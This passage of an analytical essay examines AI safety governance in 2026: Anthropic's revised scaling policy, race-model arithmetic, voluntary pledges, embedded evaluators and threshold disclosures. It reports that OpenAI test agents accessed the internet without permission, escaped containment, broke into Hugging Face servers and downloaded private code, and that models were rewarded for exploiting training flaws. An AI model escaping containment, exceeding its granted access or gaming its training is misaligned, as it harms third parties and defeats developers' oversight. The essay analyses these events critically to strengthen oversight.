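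Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.75, and the same enmity. If the leader drops out, the new leader is ahead by only 0.05. It chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. But if the second team drops out instead, the leader's advantage grows to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. In this model, Anthropic's argument holds for a leader with close rivals behind it but not for a runner-up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz considered Anthropic arguably in the lead that spring.

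Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race usually became more dangerous when there were more teams or when teams knew more about their rivals' capabilities. However, the model has only one finish line, and its teams differ in ability but not in how much they care about safety, whereas Anthropic's case depends on being more careful than the companies that would replace it.

In an invented example, a careful developer adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a less careful rival adds 5, for a total of about 8. If the careful developer stops, its 3 points disappear. The total then rises only if its exit raises the rival's risk by more than 3 points, from 5 to above 8, which is an increase of more than 60 percent. With three such rivals, an increase of just over 1 point at each would be enough.

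The effect on governments matters too. Suppose the exit would raise the rival's risk by 4 points, so that stopping makes the total 9 instead of 8. But suppose there is also a chance p that the pause leads to a law that cuts the rival's risk to 2. The expected risk after a pause is

2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 7p,

which is below 8 if p is more than one in seven. A pause that would do harm if everyone ignored it can therefore be worthwhile if there is a modest chance that someone listens. Karnofsky's argument about the grey zone amounts to saying that this chance is low.

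Nobody has measured how much a rival's risk would change. Karnofsky asserts that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, but he names none of them and gives no data. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they don't estimate its size either. The best evidence that Anthropic's presence restrains others is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks within months of its first one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This anecdote is plausible, but it comes from an interested party.

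But Amodei acknowledges in the same essay that being ahead accelerates the whole field, so if Anthropic stopped, its rivals might feel less pressure to hurry. If other companies do copy Anthropic, they may also copy its decision to drop the pause, and Williams and Freund worry that they will do so without adopting the new reports. Anyone who argues that Anthropic should stay in the race because of its influence has to count this risk too.

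A long pause by a leading company would provide better evidence. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but that pause is too recent to show how rivals respond.

### Why a company might not declare a threshold reached

The prospect of a pause also affects how a company interprets its own tests. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause on its own if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in that. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want its honesty to depend on resisting that pressure.

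For the invented company, an honest declaration would mean a pause and a loss of 22. If the declaration led only to a critical report, the loss might be 2, from bad publicity. An executive with an ambiguous test result could then call it a warning without a large loss, and outsiders would learn about the danger sooner.

Events at Anthropic just before the rewrite fit this account. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Karnofsky would say that this freed the company from a distorting rule, but its models were also about to reach that threshold.

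The argument is weak even if the pressure was as strong as Karnofsky says. When executives have a reason to misread a test, a company can soften the consequences of reading it correctly, or it can let someone else read it. Anthropic could have kept the pause and asked outside evaluators to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. To object to that, Karnofsky would have to argue that the pause itself was a bad idea, which returns to the argument about rivals.

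Disagreements about thresholds continued after Anthropic removed the trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic reported a first crossing in November 2026. METR based its view on non-public data that it might never have seen under the old system, so the new reports made the disagreement visible.

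### Who decides under version 3.4

Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on both the report and the models it covers. They then promptly tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the 2024 version of the policy, they had to inform both bodies before going ahead, so the directors and trustees now usually learn of a decision later.

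The exception is when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, in which case the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic therefore can't justify a dangerous model by pointing to its competitors' models unless the trustees, who have no shares in the company, agree. This gives the trustees a veto over a specific decision, whereas they otherwise influence releases only by choosing directors. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

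The executives have a good deal of control over whether the exception applies. They need approval only if they rely on marginal risk, which they have no reason to do if they conclude that the absolute risk is low. Because that conclusion leaves the decision with them, they have an incentive to reach it, which is a milder form of the pressure not to declare a threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people the veto would constrain, also interprets the policy, and so can decide that marginal risk didn't play a "major" role and the veto doesn't apply. The board and the trust receive the report either way, so they could object, and the trust could use its power over board seats to back up the objection.

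Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and Anthropic has cut too much from the public version for readers to judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each decide that too much has been cut. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the nearly complete report within a week of the directors and trustees getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives have normally decided by then, so a critical review can embarrass the company but doesn't delay the model.

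The board can still amend all of this without the trust's consent, even to remove the trust's veto.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend mostly on what other companies do. A model is "highly capable" here if it has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
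|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
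| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise about a lead fits the race model, in which a team that is well ahead can take precautions without being overtaken. The strongest objection to a pause, that a careless rival would benefit, also does not apply when no such rival is close. But frontier companies have seldom been far apart, and to establish that it had a lead, Anthropic would need clear evidence about models its competitors may be keeping secret.

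Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single careless one releases it. If two companies both made this promise and could see that the other was careful, each would have to stay careful. If neither could see that, neither would have to change, and a careless race could go on indefinitely. So the promise can help preserve an agreement between companies but does little to start one.

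In the earlier example, where a rival that adds 5 points of risk is close behind a developer that adds 3, none of the three promises would require the careful developer to stop. Anthropic has also reversed the effect of doubt. It used to have to apply stricter safeguards when it was unsure about a model, but now it has no duty to wait when it is unsure about its competitors.

Anthropic acknowledges that these commitments are limited and says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. An executive who wants to pause can cite that phrase, but the company can also comply by considering a pause and then continuing development.

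### Four amendments by July

The policy changed four times in its first five months. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic made explicit that it could pause even when none of its promises required it to. It also clarified that "two years of progress in one year" meant AI's overall abilities growing twice as fast, not researchers being twice as productive. Researchers who produce more ideas or lines of code don't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount.

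Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the trust more power. The trustees can now require Anthropic to have all or part of any Risk Report reviewed externally. The choice of reviewers needs their approval, where previously the company only had to consult them, and they receive regular briefings. These changes partly make up for the narrow conditions under which review is otherwise compulsory, because trustees who distrust the executives' account no longer have to wait for an especially capable model. But the trust can request a private review instead of a public one, so outsiders may never learn what the reviewers found.

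In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached it by giving a well-funded team significant help towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The model must now do more, standing in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19.

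Version 3.4, on 8 July, changed the automated research threshold again. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

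Suppose instead that progress would have slowed to a threefold increase without AI's help, and that AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, but the threshold isn't met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect one. That is defensible, but the definition also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when two of the three promises about competitors apply. A company whose AI did most of its research could therefore be subject to none of them.

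Version 3.4 also narrowed who sees the complete reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with a few passages removed, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. In return, it must disclose when it has removed something from the public version. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

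### A broken promise or a revised one

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing such risks in a report won't cause the same outcry as breaking a promise. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer a company that is honest about this to one that leaves in place a promise it won't honour. Their final verdict depends on how well Anthropic carries out the policy and whether competitors publish similar reports or only weaken their own commitments.

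Others thought honesty wasn't enough. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before needing it, but thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it, but still wanted Anthropic to answer for having made the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, said that when AI companies make promises that are expensive to keep, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due".

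The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had meanwhile used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. This closely resembles the invented company, which had already gained 10 from being believed when its promise became hard to keep. Unlike that company, Anthropic withdrew its promise before it fell due. Karnofsky had wanted to withdraw it sooner, because he thought a change at the last possible moment would send a worse signal to competitors.

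The dispute is partly about how firm the promise had been. Karnofsky points to Anthropic's power to amend the policy and to the exception for careless rivals, though he accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. When a critic complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He later said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

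Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. He wrote that the first policy and many employees' statements about it had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than now made sense, and that this showed poor judgment. He also disclosed that staff had been able to read early discussion of something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before its publication. So people inside the company could already see that the pause might be dropped while outsiders were treating it as settled. Thomas didn't think Anthropic had decided at any single moment that the commitments weren't firm.

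Anthropic didn't breach the text of its policy, because it followed its own procedure for changing it and none of its models had yet required a pause. But it had asked people to rely on the promise, and it withdrew that promise once its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it. That makes it hard to accept what Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME: "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn".

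Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told TIME he worried that, without a threshold that stops development, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever took an extended pause that seriously hurt its own interests.

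## Summer and autumn 2026: Safety incidents, temporary pauses and joint pledges

In July 2026, five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI lost control of two models it was testing. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff didn't know about the break-in for several days, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's technical report.

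Hugging Face's chief executive said in a post that the company believed OpenAI had meant no harm (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). But people inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks, and several could have stopped the tests.

### Who could have stopped OpenAI's tests

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They worried that the company could not judge how advanced the models were or keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times revealed the exchange on 29 September in a report that The Straits Times also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said that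 OpenAI took no extra security measures, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents moving through OpenAI's network, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

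The Preparedness Framework may not have required anyone to stop. The harm occurred during development, when the framework is weakest because it requires safeguards only for models at the Critical level. Even in August, OpenAI said only that its upcoming model Astra "may meet" that level for cyberattacks.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its framework required some safeguards only for models that could act on their own for long periods. The agents in July seem to have done that, so the safeguards may have applied to them. OpenAI could answer that those safeguards were meant for released models. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, outsiders would again be arguing with the author about what the text meant.

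Employees told The Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

| Who | Power over the tests | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff | Could decide whether an alert justified stopping a test | Reviewed the alert of 27 June and let the test run |
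| Top executives | Could slow the tests or pay for better monitoring | Told the two employees that the tests had to move quickly |
| The chief executive | Makes the final decision on safeguards under the framework | Reportedly left most security matters to others |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or order a halt | Unknown, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told it |

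The on-call staff had the information, but stopping the test would have delayed a schedule that top executives wanted to speed up. The committee had the power to stop the test and no stake in the schedule, but it may not have known what the staff knew.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took every safety concern seriously and had dedicated channels for reporting them. The two employees' warning reached the top of the company but made no difference, because the people who received it were also responsible for releasing the models. In Schuett's hypothetical, an engineer could go around a hostile manager to internal audit, and from there to the board, which isn't possible through a channel that ends with the executives.

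How OpenAI classified the problem may also have mattered. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers hadn't intended) to solve hard tasks. A security team looks for intruders, but on 27 June the odd behaviour came from the company's own agents. Someone trained to look for misalignment might have found that more alarming. This is a guess about why the test went on, but it suggests that such an alert should go to more than one team.

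Anthropic disclosed four similar failures, in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during evaluations. In its September assessment, it explained that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation. Google and Meta also reported incidents. Anthropic had the highest governance score of the twelve companies that SaferAI examined, but a written framework mostly covers what a model can do and who decides about it, so someone still has to check that a test described as offline is actually offline.

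### OpenAI pauses twice

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It also delayed Astra's release while it reconsidered its safety practices. A research model then gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Times report. OpenAI did release a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public.

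The August pause had some basis in a written threshold, since the framework can require a halt in development once a model is Critical. But because the model only "may meet" that threshold, the decision was still up to management, which could have ordered more tests and continued training. The September pause looks even more like a management decision, because it followed a failure to contain a model, while the framework's thresholds are based on a model's abilities. It is unclear who gave either order. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes such decisions, though the Safety and Security Committee could also have demanded a halt.

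OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping voluntarily, and it gave up at least one finished or nearly finished product. But the pause in training hurt its business much less than a long halt would have. Customers could still buy everything it already sold, and on 29 September, nine days into the pause, it presented a large set of new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

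Suppose the invented company's loss of 30 comes from a six-month pause and builds up evenly. It would then lose about 1.8 from an eleven-day pause. Even if it had never promised anything, it would gain from pausing as long as it lost less than the 8 in harm to itself that the pause avoids. It could pause for almost seven weeks and still gain, if the safeguards can be ready by then. A self-interested company would therefore choose a short pause after a public failure anyway, so OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

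### The September call to slow down

Between the two pauses, the heads of the largest AI companies said that the whole industry should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why he had come to this view. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that agents as misaligned as those at OpenAI, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

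Amodei proposed that companies take long enough to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had. He did not propose a halt to training. He thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thought extra time would now be useful because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

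The plan has three steps. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't directly slow AI development. Like the policy Anthropic adopted in February, this commitment doesn't require the company to hold back while others go ahead.

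Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours from the essay to the last of the main endorsements. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. They had not agreed on how much to slow down or what oversight should consist of, so endorsing the essay that Saturday did not require an executive to change anything.

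The main limit on slowing down, as Amodei himself pointed out, is that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader likewise can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Perrigo reports that open models, the best of which are Chinese, are widely thought to be three to six months behind the frontier. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities. If three to six months is a fair measure of the lead, American companies can't gain that much time alone without losing the lead. The gap might not close so quickly, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those improved more slowly. But on these numbers the plan needs an agreement with China, which is its hardest step.

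Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, because each side would give up little and both would be safer. The comparison is hopeful, because a company or a state could improve a model in secret on computers that also do ordinary work, whereas inspectors can count missiles.

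American companies also face a legal obstacle to coordinating, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

### Embedded evaluators

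An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei wants them to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its model training as well as its finished products. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

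Giving evaluators access to training would be a real improvement on having them test a finished model. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their training environments, which may have encouraged the behaviour seen in July. An evaluator who arrived just before release could have measured that behaviour without learning its cause. An evaluator who worked at OpenAI every day might also have heard about the two employees' emails, or asked why a test was still running after the alert of 27 June.

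Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors answer to a public authority that can give the bank orders. An embedded evaluator would be at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and the role Amodei describes includes no power to stop a test or veto a release. A company that disliked its evaluators could presumably end the arrangement.

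An evaluator's independence depends on who picks and pays it. Amodei named METR as an example. METR helped Anthropic write its first safety policy in 2023, which might make it too sympathetic, though this summer it publicly disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's models had reached a threshold. An earlier legislative proposal by Anthropic was stricter about independence. According to The Decoder, it would have required developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would have stopped them from seeking out a lenient one. Companies could adopt such a system voluntarily.

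The right to publish probably matters most. Amodei's definition has the evaluators "report incidents" without specifying whether they report to management, the board, a regulator or the public. In the earlier example of an ambiguous test result, the invented company expected to lose 4 if it released the model at once and at least 9.5 if it ran a better test first, so it preferred not to find out. Suppose an evaluator has a chance v of noticing the skipped test and may publish the fact, at a cost to the company's reputation of R. The company will now run the test if

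4 + vR > 9.5, or vR > 5.5.

If the company would lose 8 from exposure and the evaluator has a 75% chance of noticing, vR is 6, and the company runs the test. If management can block publication, vR falls to nearly zero, however good the evaluator's access is. So an evaluator can change a decision without having a veto, but one who can report only to the executives adds little to what OpenAI's two employees had already tried.

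### The White House commitment

On 29 September, the day The Times published its report, President Trump and six executives signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The agreement goes by two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as does Basu. The date, signatories and four main points match, so this is evidently one document. Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",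 which explains the second name.

Each company undertook to have four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | At what point the company must stop |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team is independent of management |
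| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | How often, and whether the public sees the results |
| Independent board committee | To have directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | Whether the committee can block a release |

This is close to the system Schuett had recommended since 2022, and SaferAI's scores from 2025 suggest that most of the signatories had not written down anything like it. If the companies keep to the agreement, their directors will hear from people whose job is to find faults. But the agreement lacks the thresholds and the promise to pause that were in the Seoul commitments.

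OpenAI already had parts of the first and fourth layers when its models attacked Hugging Face. A monitoring tool worked as intended on 27 June, and a board committee had the power to order a halt, but no one seems to have been required to tell the committee. The agreement addresses this, but a quarterly report to directors would have been little use in a crisis that developed over a few weeks.

Nobody announced any means of enforcement, Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety but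 named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

California might be better able to enforce the agreement than the White House. The president's signature has no legal effect, but a company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor could face a claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Outsiders can also check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a committee, so these promises meet Schelling's test better than a vow to be careful. But the agreement sets no deadline, so a company that hasn't appointed them can always say it is still working on it.

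The signatories and their critics disagreed about what should follow. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the agreement as a start, and its text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) found it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger.

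Pascal has the stronger case when a company would lose a lot by keeping its promise. An agreement with no penalty can get companies to set up a committee, which costs them little. But it doesn't change the hypothetical company's decision about a pause, because the company would still lose 22 by keeping its word and only 5 by breaking it.

### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

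A shared standard could prevent a company from loosening its commitments on its own, which no single company's framework can do. Anthropic was able to narrow its security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4 because only its own board had to agree. If three rivals shared a standard and all had to agree to changes, a company about to miss a deadline would need the consent of two competitors with no wish to help it. Each company would also know what the others had promised, which might keep two companies from both releasing a dangerous model because each expects the other to.

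But all three founders may want a weaker rule at the same time, for example when a company outside the group, such as Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer, releases something better. A body that the founders run and pay for would then have little reason to refuse. Much will depend on whether outsiders have votes and whether the body can expel a member or publish a finding against one.

### OpenAI's November rules

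In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported two changes since the pauses. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually search their own containment for gaps so that staff can close them. The search relies on these models to reveal what they find, and they are much like the ones that broke out in July, so it works best as an addition to human testing.

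OpenAI now also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. On 27 June the test continued because the on-call staff did not have a good enough reason to stop it. A safety case instead requires the team that wants to proceed to justify doing so. An ambiguous result should then count against going ahead, if whoever judges the case is willing to reject it. A chief executive who accepts weak arguments could make the requirement a formality.

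A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release. These reviews fill much of the gap that the Preparedness Framework left before release. Most of the damage in July came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

Finally, a central system can stop a training or testing job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure is clear, and OpenAI can test it with a drill. Such speed would help a great deal while agents were breaking into a system. In June, however, OpenAI had weeks between the alert and the break-in, and nobody gave the order. The new system will do the most good if an engineer on the night shift can use it without first asking an executive or risking punishment for a false alarm.

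These rules cover OpenAI's own operations, and OpenAI can relax them. They are still more specific than most of its earlier promises, and OpenAI would find it embarrassing to quietly reconnect its training to the internet when it has just explained in public why it cut the connection.

### Self-interest and resignations

Sceptics thought the companies were warning the public for their own benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were trying to raise money before going public, and midterm elections were close. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of human extinction distracted from existing harms, such as the military use of AI.

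Sacks instead accused the companies of wanting regulation to keep out competitors. On the evening of Amodei's essay, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI's second pause began eight days later. When the Associated Press asked about the company's motives, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois cited a recent pause in training. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

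Both replies have some merit. Anthropic did ask for rules before it had shares to sell to the public, and OpenAI did stop some work. But OpenAI's pause followed another containment failure, so the company might have paused even without concern about the industry's pace. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety. Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the delay less of a sacrifice. OpenAI's lobbying position is also hard to interpret. Altman welcomed federal standards, but Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, who opposes new rules.

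A company can profit from a true warning, and the attack on Hugging Face did happen, so the companies' motive matters less for judging the warning than for predicting what they will do next. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a week after the essay, some 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, so sounding cautious was popular and required little sacrifice. A company acting mainly from self-interest would sign pledges and take short pauses, and a sincere one might begin the same way. They would differ once caution required sacrifices for more than a few weeks.

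Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, publicly called for a pause, and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's criticism carries weight because few people would have seen more of the gap between OpenAI's safety work and its published descriptions of that work. The two resignations don't show how many colleagues agreed.

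Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, went further on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had reversed a board decision within days by threatening to leave together. If safety researchers did the same, they could put more pressure on a company than any regulator has so far. Leaving one at a time puts much less pressure on a company that can replace them, and it removes the people most likely to give the next warning.

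## November 2026: Anthropic reports crossing a threshold as it goes public

On 26 October 2026, eighteen days after Bengio urged safety researchers to leave companies like Anthropic, Anthropic (2026) filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. A company that goes public has to issue a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks to investors. In the second amendment to its prospectus, filed before the sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. Two days later, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

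### Three statements about one threshold

Anthropic wrote about the threshold, or about the acceleration it measures, four times in just over two weeks:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not recognize a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
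| 9 November | System card (technical description) of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model | It didn't think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

The last three statements can seem to conflict because they are about different things. The 2 November warning was a forecast, the system card covered a single model, and the 10 November determination was about how fast Anthropic's research as a whole was moving.

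The policy allows for this difference because there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to that. The other requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

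If AI has already raised the pace to 1.9 times the baseline and Anthropic expects its next model to raise it to 2.2, the company has met the threshold even though its current model hasn't.

Counting expectations is reasonable because a benchmark score measures a model that researchers finished some time ago, so a company that waits for the scores to prove an acceleration will find out late. Anthropic itself described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". But outsiders can check a measurement much more easily than a forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

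### What the threshold required

Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds might have forced the company to pause. Under version 3.4, most of what follows is research, monitoring and reporting:

| What the policy attaches to the threshold | Can it hold up a model? |
|---|---|
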